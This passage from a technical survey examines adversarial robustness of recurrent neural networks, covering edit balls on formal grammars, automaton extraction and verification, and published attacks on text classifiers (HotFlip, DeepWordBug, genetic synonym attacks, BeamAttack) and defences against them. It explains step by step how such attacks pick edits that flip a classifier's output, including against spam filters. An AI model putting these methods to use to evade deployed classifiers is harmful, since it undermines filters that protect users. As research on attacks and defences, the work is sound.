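In grammar 5, the even-parity language, no single edit to an accepted string preserves its label. A substitution lowers one symbol's count by one and raises the other's by one, so both counts go from even to odd. An insertion or a deletion makes one count odd. Two edits can preserve the label, as in changing 0011 to 0101, but the ball of radius 2 around 0011 still contains all 12 strings that are one edit away, and these have the wrong label.

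An edit ball can therefore be both too large and too small. The ball of radius 1 around 1111 includes 0111, which has a different correct label, and leaves out 11111111, which has the same label but is four edits away. A larger radius brings in more strings of both kinds. As with the toy network, requiring the same answer on the whole ball would penalise correct answers. Under grammar 5, a network that made no mistakes would fail this requirement on every accepted string, while a network that accepted every string would meet it.

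### Average edit distance

Wang and colleagues also wanted a single number for how far apart a language's accepted and rejected strings are. They take all strings of length $N$, find each accepted string's distance to the nearest rejected one and each rejected string's distance to the nearest accepted one, average each group, and take the mean of the two averages:

$$D^N=\tfrac12\left(\frac{1}{|X_p|}\sum_{x\in X_p} d(x,X_n)+\frac{1}{|X_n|}\sum_{x\in X_n} d(x,X_p)\right),$$

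where $X_p$ contains the accepted strings of length $N$ and $X_n$ the rejected ones.

For 1* at length 8, the sum is easy to do by hand. The only accepted string is 11111111, and one substitution makes it a rejected string, so the first average is 1. The other 255 strings are rejected, and each needs as many substitutions as it has 0s. All 256 strings together contain $8\times128=1024$ zeros, so the second average is 1024/255, or about 4.02. The result is

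$$D^8=\tfrac12\left(1+\tfrac{1024}{255}\right)\approx 2.51.$$

The published values, and the limits that Wang and colleagues give for very long strings, are:

| Grammar | Length 8 | Length 10 | Length 12 | Length 14 | Stated limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.51 | 3.00 | 3.50 | 4.00 | infinite |
| 2 | 2.51 | 3.00 | 3.50 | 4.00 | infinite |
| 7 | 1.17 | 1.31 | 1.51 | 1.75 | infinite |
| 3 | 1.13 | 1.18 | 1.24 | 1.30 | above 1 |
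| 4 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.18 | 1.22 | above 1 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |

They take a small value as a sign that the language is complex and hard to learn robustly, and they use the limits to sort the grammars into three classes.

The classes are less distinct than the last column suggests, because the limit for grammars 3 and 4 is infinite too. If a long random string is cut into blocks of three symbols, one block in eight is 000, and each of these needs at least one substitution before grammar 4 accepts the string. The average distance of the rejected strings is therefore at least $N/24$, which grows without bound. The same argument works for grammar 3 with blocks of four and the forbidden block 0101. The grammars do differ in how fast the number of accepted strings grows with length, which Wang and colleagues also use to separate them. This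 number grows like a power of the length for grammars 1, 2 and 7, exponentially but more slowly than $2^N$ for 3 and 4, and in proportion to $2^N$ for 5 and 6.

The measure also compares only strings of equal length, so it never counts adding or removing a 1, the edits that matter most for 1*. Grammars 2 and 5 accept no strings of odd length, so one of the two averages is undefined at odd lengths, and the published table lists only even lengths. In their comparative study, Wang and colleagues argue that fixing the length lets them use Hamming distance. But a deletion combined with an insertion also preserves length, and the pair can replace many substitutions. For example, deleting the first 0 of 0101 and adding a 0 at the end gives 1010, which would otherwise take four substitutions. The values for grammar 2 would be lower if the measure allowed such edits.

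The mean of the two averages is misleading for robustness. Grammars 1 and 2 have the largest values in the table because their rejected strings are, on average, many edits from acceptance. Their accepted strings are only one edit from rejection, so the large values don't indicate much room for harmless edits. Wang and colleagues left both grammars out of their robustness test, along with 5 and 6, because almost every neighbour of an accepted string is rejected.

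### One edit in a string of 200 symbols

The test covered grammars 3, 4 and 7 and the five architectures described earlier: Elman, second-order, multiplicative integration, LSTM and GRU. In each trial, Wang and colleagues drew 100 accepted and 100 rejected strings of length 200 that the network already classified correctly. For each one, they generated the strings within one edit and discarded those that the true automaton labelled differently. If the network gave a wrong answer on any string that remained, the original counted as a failure. Adversarial accuracy is the share of originals without a failure, and they averaged it over 30 trials. (Their printed algorithm divides the failures by the string length instead of the number of strings. That must be a slip, since 100 failures divided by 200 could never bring the score below 0.5.)

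Of the 30 scores, 25 were 1.00. The LSTM scored 0.96 on the rejected strings of grammar 3. On the accepted strings of grammar 7, the LSTM scored 0.98, and the Elman network and the GRU each scored 0.99. The only bad score was the Elman network's 0.04 on the accepted strings of grammar 3, which means that for 96% of the strings it classified correctly, some harmless edit made it answer wrongly.

The networks had trained on short strings, so a test at length 200 also measures whether they still work on strings far longer than any they have seen. In the comparative study, the training strings for grammar 3 had between 4 and 12 symbols. For the robustness test, Wang and colleagues say only that the strings were short and refer to an earlier paper for the lengths. The results therefore don't establish that Elman networks are fragile and the others robust. Wang and colleagues also tested the Elman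 network on grammar 3 at lengths from 100 to 200 and concluded that it does not generalise to long strings.

They started only from strings that the network classified correctly, but plain inaccuracy could still explain a poor score, because each string has so many neighbours. By the formulas given earlier, a string of 200 bits has more than 400. Suppose that 300 of them keep the label and that the network misclassifies 1% of strings of this length, independently of each other. The chance that it gets all 300 right is $0.99^{300}$, or about 0.05. With 200 such neighbours, it is 0.13. A network that is 99% accurate on long strings could thus score about as badly as the Elman network did, with no special weakness to edits.

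Real errors are surely not independent, since neighbouring strings share almost all their symbols, so this calculation only shows that a small error rate could be enough. Settling this would require the Elman network's ordinary accuracy on random accepted strings of length 200, or a second test with networks trained at that length. The score of 0.04 would be unremarkable if ordinary accuracy were 99%, but if it were 99.99%, the errors would have to cluster around correctly classified strings, which would be a real weakness to small edits.

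The three grammars are also hard to compare because they differ in how many of a string's neighbours keep its label. A string of 50 0s, 50 1s, 50 0s and 50 1s has 406 neighbours, but only 14 keep the label under grammar 7. Eight of these add or remove one symbol in a block, and six move a border between blocks by one place. The LSTM's 0.98 on grammar 7 came from far fewer attempts per string than its 1.00 on grammar 4, where typically several hundred neighbours keep the label. Wang and colleagues attribute the failures on grammar 7 to overfitting, because its training data contain so few accepted strings.

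High scores on rejected strings are weaker evidence of robustness than they seem. A random string of 200 bits needs about 14 substitutions before it contains no 000, so after any single edit it still contains many, and the network has to detect only one of them to reject the string. The scores of 1.00 on accepted strings are better evidence. In 30 trials, the second-order network and the multiplicative-integration network made no mistakes on 3,000 accepted strings of grammar 4. If the program went through the full edit ball, they also made none on more than a million label-preserving neighbours.

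### Extracting an automaton from the network

A true automaton is available only for languages that someone has already described exactly. Wang and colleagues hoped to do without one by extracting an automaton from the trained network and using it as a substitute oracle. They proceed in three steps:

1. They run the network on many strings and record the hidden state after every symbol. A clustering method, k-means, sorts these lists of numbers into $K$ groups around $K$ centres, and each group becomes one state.
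2. For every group and symbol, they count which group the next hidden state falls into, and keep the most frequent transitions.
3. A standard algorithm merges states that behave alike, which leaves the smallest automaton that accepts the same strings.

The toy network from the beginning shows why this can work. Its one hidden number is 0 until the first 1 arrives and stays above 0.99 afterwards. Clustering finds two groups, and the counts give one transition from the low group to the high one. The result is the automaton that accepts strings containing a 1.

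Wang and colleagues ran 130 extractions for each network and grammar, combining 10 random starting states with 13 values of $K$, from 3 to 15. From second-order networks, they recovered the correct automaton every time for grammar 1, half the time for grammar 3, and 75% of the time on average. For grammars 5 and 6, they recovered a correct automaton only from the second-order and multiplicative-integration networks. An extraction may fail because the network did not learn the language or because the clustering put two different states in one group.

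An automaton that is nearly right may be a poor oracle. In *Adversarial Models for Deterministic Finite Automata*, Zhang, Wang and Giles (2020) attacked the automaton itself, redirecting a single transition so as to do the most damage. They measured the overlap between the old and new languages as the number of strings that both automata accept divided by the number that at least one accepts, for strings of up to 20 symbols. One redirected transition reduced the overlap from 1 to 0.0015 for grammar 3, 0.15 for grammar 5 and 0.025 for grammar 7. Transitions redirected at random did less harm, with average overlaps between 0.23 and 0.34, but even those automata would be too inaccurate to decide which edits are allowed.

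The Tomita automata are immune to adversarial examples because they define the correct labels. Zhang and colleagues call automata "naturally immune to adversarial examples" because they are deterministic, but a trained recurrent network is normally deterministic too, and its answers can still be wrong. An extracted automaton with a wrong transition has adversarial examples, like any other faulty classifier.

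Using the extracted automaton as an oracle is also circular. A faithful automaton copies the network's mistakes, so it cannot reveal them, and if the two disagree on a string, either could be wrong. Wang and colleagues accept that with an extracted automaton as oracle, the procedure tests how faithful the extraction is, and they used the true automata for the robustness scores. To measure faithfulness, they mislabeled four training strings and compared each network with its automaton on test data. Most networks agreed with their automata on at least 89% of strings. For multiplicative integration, one of the two architectures that withstood every edit, agreement was 69% on grammar 4 and 40% on grammar 7, though these figures come from single runs with $K=20$ and improved with larger $K$.

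### Learning an automaton by asking questions

Unlike clustering, the L\* algorithm, which Angluin published in 1987, doesn't need access to the hidden states. It needs only answers to two kinds of question about an unknown language. A membership query asks whether a given string belongs to the language. An equivalence query asks whether a proposed automaton is correct and, if it isn't, for a counterexample, which is a string the automaton misclassifies. If the language is regular and all answers are correct, L\* finds the smallest automaton in a number of steps polynomial in the size of that automaton and the length of the longest counterexample.

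A recurrent network answers membership queries immediately by reading the string. Nobody can answer the equivalence query exactly, because that would mean comparing the network and the automaton on infinitely many strings. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) use a substitute in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*. They build a second, simplified model of the network in a different way and compare the automaton L\* proposes with that model, according to Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2022) in *Analysis of recurrent neural networks via property-directed verification of surrogate models*. Wang and colleagues note that extraction through queries works well for small alphabets but becomes extremely slow for networks that do complicated work.

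Khmelnitsky and colleagues had a narrower aim, which they first set out in *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020). They do not try to describe the whole network. They want to know whether it breaks one given rule, and they write the rule as an automaton that accepts all permitted strings. The rule need not define the full language. No finite automaton can recognise valid XML documents, for example, but one can check that every opening tag has a matching closing tag somewhere after it. The search goes like this:

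1. L\* proposes an automaton $H$ that agrees with all the network's answers so far.
2. A program checks, exactly, whether every string that $H$ accepts obeys the rule. If some string breaks it, the network reads that string. If the network accepts it as well, the search has found a real error and stops. If not, L\* uses the string to correct $H$.
3. If $H$ obeys the rule, the program draws random strings and looks for one that the network accepts and $H$ rejects. Any such string goes to L\* as a correction. If none turns up, the program reports that the network obeys the rule.

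Even a crude first $H$ can point to an error, so the search may end long before L\* has a good model of the network.

To test this, Khmelnitsky and colleagues generated 30 random automata with up to 30 states over five letters, trained an LSTM on each to more than 95% accuracy on the training strings, and made 138 rules. Each rule permitted every string in the true language and some others, so if the network accepted a string that broke the rule, that was certainly an error. They compared their method with two simpler ones: reading random strings until one breaks the rule, and extracting a complete automaton before checking the rule. All three methods had ten minutes per case.

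| Method | Cases with an error found, of 138 | Average time | Average length of the string found | Average number of strings read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property-directed search | 109 | 21 s | 11 | 28,318 |
| Random strings | 122 | 92 s | 111 | 286,063 |
| Extraction, then checking | 30 | 444 s | 7 | 3,701,916 |

Complete extraction took the longest, missed most of the errors, and built automata with 319 states on average, compared with 26 for the new property-directed search. Testing random strings found errors in 13 more cases than the property-directed search, but the property-directed search was quicker and found strings a tenth as long, which makes it much easier to see what went wrong.

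Part of its lead in speed probably comes from how each method decides when to stop. Khmelnitsky and colleagues wanted to be 99.95% sure that fewer than one random string in 2,000 breaks the rule. For random testing, their formula requires $\ln(2/\gamma)/(2\varepsilon^2)$ strings, or about 16.6 million with $\varepsilon=\gamma=0.0005$. For the other two methods, their formula requires about 16,600 strings at the first check and somewhat more at each later one. But about 15,200 random strings without an error give the same assurance, because $(1-0.0005)^{15{,}200}$ is about 0.0005. Random testing could have stopped far earlier when it found no errors.

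The choice of strings in step 3 also affects how often errors are found. In a separate comparison with a five-minute limit, plain random strings revealed errors in 94 cases, and strings generated with the help of $H$ did so in 109. A search that prioritized strings the network scored close to its threshold found errors in only 30, so borderline scores were a poor guide to where these networks went wrong.

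The errors often came in families of strings that repeat the same letters. In one case the search found that a network wrongly accepted abcee. The letters abce formed a loop in $H$, leading back to the same state, so Khmelnitsky and colleagues repeated them, and the network wrongly accepted the string with every number of repetitions from 1 to 100. They looked for such loops in all 109 cases and found them in 81, counting a loop if more than 20 of the 100 repeated strings gave an error. The first and last strings in the abce family show the same mistake but are 396 edits apart, so a search limited to a few edits around either one would never reach the other.

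### Applying the search to edit balls

Khmelnitsky and colleagues also used the method to check robustness in *Property-Directed Verification and Robustness Certification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021). The method applies because an edit ball, the set of strings within $r$ edits of $x$, is a regular language. To decide whether a string is in the ball, an automaton only has to track which positions in $x$ it may have reached and how many edits each would have taken, and there are finitely many combinations. The method can therefore check the rule "the network accepts everything in the ball" as it would any other rule.

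They define robustness by probability. Let $\mathcal N_r$ be the set of strings within distance $r$ of an accepted string. The network is $\varepsilon$-robust if

$$\Pr\big(\text{a random string lies in } \mathcal N_r \text{ and the network rejects it}\big)<\varepsilon.$$

Almost any network satisfies their definition as written, because the random string is drawn from all strings over the alphabet, and hardly any of those lie near $x$. If $x$ has 50 letters from an alphabet of two, about 2.4 million of the $2^{50}$ strings of that length lie within five substitutions of it. The probability of drawing one of them is at most about two in a billion, far below the $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 that they used, so a network that rejected all of these nearby strings would still count as robust. Drawing the random strings only from those within the allowed distance of $x$ would fix the definition, and the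 two sampling methods that they ran for comparison do this.

A second difficulty is that the definition takes no account of the correct labels of the neighbours. It counts every string in the ball that the network rejects as an adversarial example, even if the string deserves rejection. In the experiments this did no harm, because Khmelnitsky and colleagues chose languages and distances for which no permitted edit changes the label:

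- The first language contains all strings of even length over two letters, and the attacker may only substitute letters, which leaves the length alone.
- In the second, every string begins and ends with c and has only a and b in between. The distance between two strings is infinite unless both belong to the language, so the attacker can never leave it.
- The last two describe a communication protocol and the actions on a shopping website. The attacker may only insert a dummy letter, which every state of the automaton ignores.

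They trained LSTM networks to 100% accuracy on all four languages and checked strings of 50 to 500 letters with up to five edits. All three methods reported every network as robust. On the first two languages, the property-directed search took 15.7 seconds on average, compared with 24.0 for random edits and 32.5 for sampling from an automaton for the ball. The sampling methods were faster on strings of fewer than 30 letters, where they could cover most of the ball, and slower on long ones.

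These edit rules are safe only because the experimenters knew each language and chose a distance to suit it. The same check on the even-parity language, with one substitution allowed, would have listed a perfect network's correct answers as adversarial examples.

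## Attacks on recurrent text classifiers under different edit rules

Film reviews have no automaton to supply the correct label after an edit, so researchers who attack text classifiers choose an edit rule, which specifies the changes the attacker may make, and hope that these changes don't alter the correct label. The loosest rule lets any word replace any other. Stricter rules allow only changing a few characters or only replacing words with near-synonyms.

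### Any word may replace any other

Papernot and colleagues used the loosest rule in their attack on the film-review LSTM described earlier. The attacker may replace any word in the review with any word in the dictionary. The attack is white-box, meaning that the attacker knows all the network's parameters.

To choose a replacement, the attacker needs to know how the output responds to each word. A recurrent network feeds its state back into itself, so Papernot and colleagues first unrolled it: they wrote out the update once per word, with each copy passing its state to the next. This turns the loop into an ordinary chain of functions, and the chain rule of calculus then gives the Jacobian, the table of derivatives

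$$J[i,j]=\frac{\partial f_j}{\partial x_i}$$

of every output $f_j$ with respect to every input word $x_i$. Each word is a list of 128 numbers, so each entry of the table is also a list of 128 numbers. Its signs show which way to move each number to strengthen output $j$, and the attacker wants to move the opposite way. With $y$ as the network's current answer and $D$ as the dictionary, the attack runs as follows:

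1. Pick a word $x_i$ in the review.
2. Find the dictionary word $z$ that minimises $\|\mathrm{sgn}(x_i-z)-\mathrm{sgn}(J[i,y])\|$, so that going from $x_i$ to $z$ weakens the current answer in as many of the 128 numbers as possible.
3. Put $z$ in place of $x_i$. If the network's answer is still $y$, go back to step 1.

The three-word vocabulary used earlier, with "good" at (0.8, 0.3), "fine" at (0.7, 0.5) and "bad" at (0.6, −0.4), shows how step 2 chooses a word. Lowering both numbers worsened the network's prediction, so the signs of the Jacobian are (+, +). The difference "good" minus "fine" has signs (+, −), and "good" minus "bad" has signs (+, +), so the attack picks "bad", whose signs match the Jacobian's. Every candidate is a real word, so the attack avoids gradient steps that end between words. But step 2 compares only signs, so a distant word can match as well as a near one.

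Papernot and colleagues changed an average of 9.18 words per review, in reviews averaging 71.06 words, and the LSTM misclassified all 2,000 of them. The 100% error rate is not very informative, because the attack has no limit on the number of changes and stops only when the classification flips. The average number of changes is more informative, but it comes from training reviews, which the network had learned to classify perfectly. The network classified 78.21% of test reviews correctly, and the number of changes needed there could be different.

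In one example, the attack replaced the first word of "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night" with "Excellent". A reader can still tell that the reviewer disliked the film, so the network's new answer is a mistake. But the new sentence is ungrammatical, because none of the attack's three steps checks whether a replacement fits the words around it. Papernot and colleagues left grammar to future work. The steps don't check meaning either. If the attack turned "a good film" into "a bad film", the network would be right to change its answer, but the attack would still be counted as a success.

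### A few characters may change

People can usually read a misspelled word, so a rule that allows a few wrong letters has a better chance of preserving the label. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, showed how to find the most damaging letters with the gradient. Their network reads one-hot characters. Write $x_{ij}$ for the vector of the $j$-th character of the $i$-th word. Replacing character $a$ with $b$ lowers the entry for $a$ from 1 to 0 and raises the entry for $b$ from 0 to 1, so the straight-line estimate of how much the error $c$ grows is

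$$\frac{\partial c}{\partial x_{ij}^{(b)}}-\frac{\partial c}{\partial x_{ij}^{(a)}}.$$

HotFlip picks the position and the new character for which this difference is largest. Suppose that at the last letter of "mood" the derivative is 0.1 for "d" and 0.8 for "P". The estimate for changing "mood" to "mooP" is then 0.7. Running the network once forwards and once backwards gives all the derivatives, so the attacker can rank all 27,600 substitutions in the 400-character text from earlier without trying them. In one published example, this edit changed the predicted category of a news item about Soweto from "World", with 57% confidence, to "Sci/Tech", with 95%.

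The gradient does not directly estimate the effect of an insertion, so Ebrahimi and colleagues give every word a fixed number of character slots, with padding at the end. Inserting a letter then amounts to several substitutions, because it shifts each later letter of that word by one slot without moving the next word. They sum the estimates for the $N$ substitutions and divide by $\sqrt{2N}$, so that an insertion doesn't score higher merely because it changes many slots.

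To make several edits, the attack uses a beam search, which keeps the ten most promising altered texts at each step and computes a new gradient for each. The target classifier built a vector for each word from its characters and passed these vectors to a two-layer LSTM, which sorted news items into four topics. The attacker could change up to 10% of the characters, but each altered word had to be outside the vocabulary, which ruled out changes such as "good" to "food". The attack succeeded on more than 90% of the texts even when success required at least 90% confidence in the wrong topic. When success required only 50% confidence, the attack changed 4.18% of the characters on average.

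So few edits were enough partly because the network gave misspellings vectors close to those of other words. The vector for "loral", an edit of "local", was closest to that of "moral", and the vector for "pas!t" was closest to that of "pasturing".

A black-box attacker sees only the network's output scores and has no gradient. Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, introduced DeepWordBug for this case. It ranks the words by importance and then misspells the top ones. Two of its scores make use of the fact that a recurrent network can read any part of a text:

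$$\mathrm{head}(x_i)=F(x_1,\dots,x_i)-F(x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}),$$
$$\mathrm{tail}(x_i)=F(x_i,\dots,x_n)-F(x_{i+1},\dots,x_n),$$

where $F$ is the score for the predicted label. The toy network that detects a 1 shows why both are useful. In 0101000, changing either 1 alone leaves the answer as it was, so testing single replacements would rate both as unimportant. The head score is high for the first 1, where the state jumps from 0 to 0.995, and the tail score is high for the last 1. A weighted sum of the two scores finds both.

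DeepWordBug then swaps two letters in each chosen word, or substitutes, deletes or inserts one. Against a network that reads whole words, the type of edit hardly matters, because nearly every misspelling falls outside the dictionary and becomes the same "unknown" token. The main target was a BiLSTM, a pair of LSTMs that read the text in opposite directions. With up to 30 edits, ranking words by tail scores removed 68% of its accuracy on average over eight datasets, while ranking them by head scores removed 44%.

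A limit of 30 edits is large for short texts. The news items average 41 words and one substitution ruins a word, so the attacker can ruin about three quarters of an average item. Accuracy on the news items fell from 90.5% to 21.3%, which is worse than guessing among four topics. In emails averaging 190 words, the same limit covers 16% of the words, and a spam filter's accuracy still fell from 96.4% to 25.8%. Misspelling randomly chosen words lowered accuracy on the news items only to 89.3%, which is surprising because 30 misspellings would leave about ten words intact in an average item, however they were chosen. The random baseline may not have made all 30 edits.

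The spam result also depends on the dataset. About 70% of its "unknown" tokens occur in spam, so misspelling words pushes an email towards the spam label. The attack therefore works better at making legitimate email look like spam than at disguising spam, which is what a spammer wants to do.

In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) limited the attacker much more tightly, to one or two edits per sentence. The attacker may change only the inner letters of a word, and may not edit stop words (very common words such as "the") or words shorter than four letters. For single edits, they tried every permitted change until one worked, so their adversarial accuracy doesn't depend on the quality of the search. Two edits reduced both BiLSTMs and BERT, a transformer, to the accuracy of random guessing on short film reviews.

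Pruthi and colleagues found that networks reading characters or pieces of words were more vulnerable than networks reading whole words. Gao and colleagues seem to have found the reverse, since their word-level BiLSTM lost 68% of its accuracy and a convolutional network reading characters lost 48%. The difference in architecture may be one reason, but the edit rules probably matter too. An attacker allowed only one edit needs many different inputs to choose from. A word-level network offers few, because most misspellings of a word become the same "unknown" token, whereas a character-level network receives a different input for each. With 30 edits, the attacker can turn most of the words in a short text into "unknown" tokens, while a character-level network still receives hundreds of unchanged characters.

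### Only near-synonyms may replace a word

Misspellings are easy to notice, and a spelling checker can remove many of them. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, instead replaced words with correctly spelled words of similar meaning. Their black-box attack alters one word at a time:

1. Pick a word at random, favouring words with many close neighbours and skipping articles and prepositions.
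2. List its eight nearest neighbours in an embedding that other researchers had adjusted to bring synonyms together, and drop any that are more than 0.5 away.
3. Rank the rest with a language model by how well they fit the surrounding words, and keep the best four.
4. Insert the one that most raises the network's score for the wrong label.

A genetic algorithm combines such changes. It starts with 60 altered versions of the review and scores each by the probability that the network gives to the wrong label. It keeps the best version for the next generation. To make each of the others, it picks two parents, favouring high scores, takes each word from either parent at random, and alters one more word. The attack fails if it needs more than 20 generations or would have to change more than 20% of the words.

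The target was an LSTM that classified 90% of test reviews correctly. On 1,000 reviews that it had classified correctly, the attack succeeded 97% of the time and changed 14.7% of the words on average. In one review, "terrible acting" became "horrific acting" and "kids" became "youngsters", and the network's prediction changed from negative with 78% confidence to positive with 60% confidence. Readers mostly gave the altered reviews their original labels.

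The share of changed words is close to the 13% that Papernot and colleagues needed, although step 3 leaves at most four candidates per word instead of 10,000. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different LSTMs and one was measured on training reviews. The stricter rule still leaves an enormous perturbation set. Alzantot and colleagues cut the reviews to 100 words, and changing 20 of those, with four options for each, gives about $6\times10^{32}$ different texts.

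In a set of this size, the attack's success rate depends heavily on the search method. When Alzantot and colleagues applied the four steps greedily, without a population, to the same network under the same edit rule, the success rate was 52%. Anyone who had run only the greedy attack would have greatly overestimated the LSTM's robustness.

Small differences in the rules also give two attacks with the same name different perturbation sets. *TextAttack* (2020) describes a software library that defines each attack as a search method plus a list of constraints. Its version of this attack includes the 20% limit, the embedding distance and the language model, but also forbids changing the same word twice. The original description has no such ban. Step 1 picks from the current version of the review, so a word can change several times, each time by up to 0.5, and end up far from the original word.

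Ebrahimi and colleagues tried an even stricter word rule with HotFlip. The attacker could change only one or two words and could not replace stop words. Each replacement had to have the same part of speech as the original word and a very similar embedding. Under this rule they found adversarial examples for only 41 short reviews, 2% of those the network had classified correctly. The network was convolutional, so the result does not measure the robustness of an LSTM, but it shows that an attack that succeeds nearly every time against one network can fail almost completely against another under a stricter rule.

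### Recurrent classifiers beside transformers

Recent studies mostly include LSTMs as a point of comparison for transformers. Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026), in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, ran three word-replacement attacks on the same LSTM, convolutional network and BERT. A2T looks for synonyms in an adjusted embedding. BAE asks BERT for words that fit the gap. GAversary, their own genetic algorithm, chooses words that suit the context and has no constraint on meaning or part of speech. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

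| Data and network | No attack | A2T | BAE | GAversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, LSTM | 77.86 | 38.56 | 24.95 | 7.04 |
| Film reviews, convolutional | 76.83 | 44.28 | 27.58 | 5.82 |
| Film reviews, BERT | 84.24 | 59.76 | 36.49 | 19.51 |
| News topics, LSTM | 91.63 | 77.49 | 73.53 | 62.08 |
| News topics, convolutional | 91.57 | 82.22 | 73.93 | 56.89 |
| News topics, BERT | 95.14 | 82.86 | 81.55 | 73.17 |

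BERT keeps the highest accuracy in every column, but recurrence is probably not the main reason the LSTM does worse. The convolutional network has no recurrence and does about as badly, with higher accuracy than the LSTM under A2T and BAE and lower accuracy under GAversary. Unlike both, BERT was trained on a huge amount of general text before it was trained on reviews or news, and this may explain more of its lead than how it processes a sequence.

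The choice of attack affects accuracy more than the choice of architecture. On film reviews, the LSTM under A2T is more accurate than BERT under BAE or GAversary. GAversary is more effective partly because its edit rule is looser. It changed about 20% of the words in the reviews, compared with 11% to 14% for the other two attacks, and its edits included replacing "the" with "per".

*Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) compared a BiLSTM, BERT and RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT that had also undergone adversarial training (training on attacked texts). BeamAttack ranks words by their influence on the classifier's answer. It then tries deleting each word or replacing it with one that a language model suggests for the context, and a beam search keeps the most damaging versions. Requiring replacements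 to fit the context is a weak restriction. In one text "stopped being together" became "stopped being pants", and human judges found that only 7% of a sample of altered texts kept the original meaning.

Averaged over their five tasks, which include detecting rumours and propaganda, the success rates in per cent are:

| Attack | BiLSTM | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug (misspellings) | 44 | 36 | 26 |
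| BERT-ATTACK (words suggested by BERT) | 85 | 72 | 57 |
| OpenFact (several attacks combined) | 95 | 93 | 92 |
| BeamAttack (replacements and deletions) | 99 | 95 | 97 |

The BiLSTM is the weakest in every row, but its gap to RoBERTa is 28 points under BERT-ATTACK and only 2 under BeamAttack. When an attack nearly always succeeds, its success rates are too similar to compare the networks, but the number of times it runs each network can still show a difference, at least on some tasks. On propaganda, BeamAttack ran the BiLSTM about 590 times per text and RoBERTa about 10,300 times, partly because Fazla and colleagues gave the attack a wider search against RoBERTa.

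*SEP-Attack* (2026) shows the same ceiling on long film reviews, with success rates close to 100% against an LSTM, a convolutional network and BERT. It reports beating the next-best attack by 33.8% on the LSTM and 53.7% on BERT. If these are percentage points, the next-best attack succeeded on about 66% of reviews against the LSTM and 46% against BERT, so it still showed a difference between the two models.

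Fazla and colleagues also counted how many words each successful attack had changed. Among successes with one to three changes, the BiLSTM had the most, followed by BERT and then RoBERTa. With four or more changes, the order reversed. Nearly every attack succeeded, so a network with more successes at one to three changes had fewer left at four or more. For example, if the attack succeeds on 100 texts for each network, and needs at most three changes on 90 of them for the BiLSTM and 70 for RoBERTa, then 10 successes are left for the BiLSTM and 30 for RoBERTa. Both orderings reflect that the BiLSTM can usually be fooled with fewer changes, and the reversal does not mean that it becomes more robust as the attacker gets more edits.

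### Defences built for one kind of edit

A common defence is adversarial training. Ebrahimi and colleagues trained their LSTM-based network on texts with HotFlip substitutions, which reduced the attack's success rate from 98.16% to 69.32%. Training on randomly chosen substitutions reduced it only to 95.63%, so the choice of training examples matters even within one kind of edit. They left insertions and deletions out of training and testing because these take much longer to generate, so the 69.32% applies only to substitutions.

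Gao and colleagues trained a network on 20,000 DeepWordBug texts, and its accuracy on such texts rose from about 12% to 62%. Alzantot and colleagues added 1,000 adversarial reviews, made by substituting synonyms, to the LSTM's training data. These examples cover very little of a set with $10^{32}$ members. The LSTM then classified nearly all of the added reviews correctly, but new attacks succeeded as often as before.

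What happens when the attacker switches to another edit is clearest in Gao and colleagues' test of a spelling corrector. They placed it in front of an LSTM that sorted news with 88.45% accuracy and varied the edit:

| Edit to each chosen word | Accuracy without corrector (%) | Accuracy with corrector (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One insertion | 12.28 | 82.07 |
| One swap | 14.77 | 77.34 |
| One substitution | 12.28 | 74.85 |
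| One deletion | 14.06 | 62.43 |
| Two substitutions | 11.90 | 54.54 |
| Two deletions | 14.25 | 33.67 |

All six edits are about equally harmful without the corrector, because each produces "unknown" tokens. With the corrector, accuracy ranges from 82% to 34% depending on the edit. Testing only insertions would make the corrector look like a near-complete solution, but an attacker who knew about the corrector would delete two letters instead.

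Pruthi and colleagues built a better corrector from a recurrent network. It represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and a count of each letter in between. A BiLSTM then predicts the intended word from this representation and the rest of the sentence. If the corrector doesn't recognise a word, it can leave the word unchanged, replace it with a neutral word such as "a", or use a second recogniser with a larger vocabulary.

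The attacker's freedom now depends on how many different outputs the recogniser produces. Pruthi and colleagues measure this with a quantity they call sensitivity:

$$S=\mathbb E_s\left[\frac{\#\{\text{distinct inputs the classifier receives from } s'_1,\dots,s'_n\}}{n}\right],$$

where $s'_1,\dots,s'_n$ are the permitted misspellings of a sentence $s$. If 100 misspellings lead to only five different inputs, the sensitivity for that sentence is 0.05 and the attacker really has five choices. A recogniser that gets more words right may still be worse protection if its mistakes are more varied, and Pruthi and colleagues did find that better word recognition did not always make the classifier more robust.

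They tested the recogniser in front of BERT, which scored 90.3% on unaltered reviews. The table shows accuracy after the worst single edit:

| Edit | Adversarial training (%) | Word recogniser (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Swap two inner letters | 69.2 | 88.3 |
| Drop an inner letter | 63.6 | 81.1 |
| Add an inner letter | 50.0 | 78.0 |

The recogniser does best on swaps because they hardly change its input. The BiLSTM receives each word as its first letter, its last letter and counts of the letters in between, so "beautiful" and "beuatiful" give it the same input. Dropping or adding a letter changes the counts, so the defence is weaker against these edits.

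The defence suits this edit rule because both rest on the finding that people can read words with jumbled inner letters. The rule forbids changing a first letter, so these scores don't cover an attacker who does. The recogniser probably wouldn't stop synonyms, because it was trained to restore misspelled words, and "horrific" in place of "terrible" is spelled correctly. The same mismatch appeared earlier with DeBERTa, where training against small shifts in the embeddings did almost nothing against misspellings. Certified training, which tries to bound the effect of every permitted edit, also has to fix the rule in advance. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025), for example, trains BiLSTMs and other networks against word substitutions.

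### Reading a success rate

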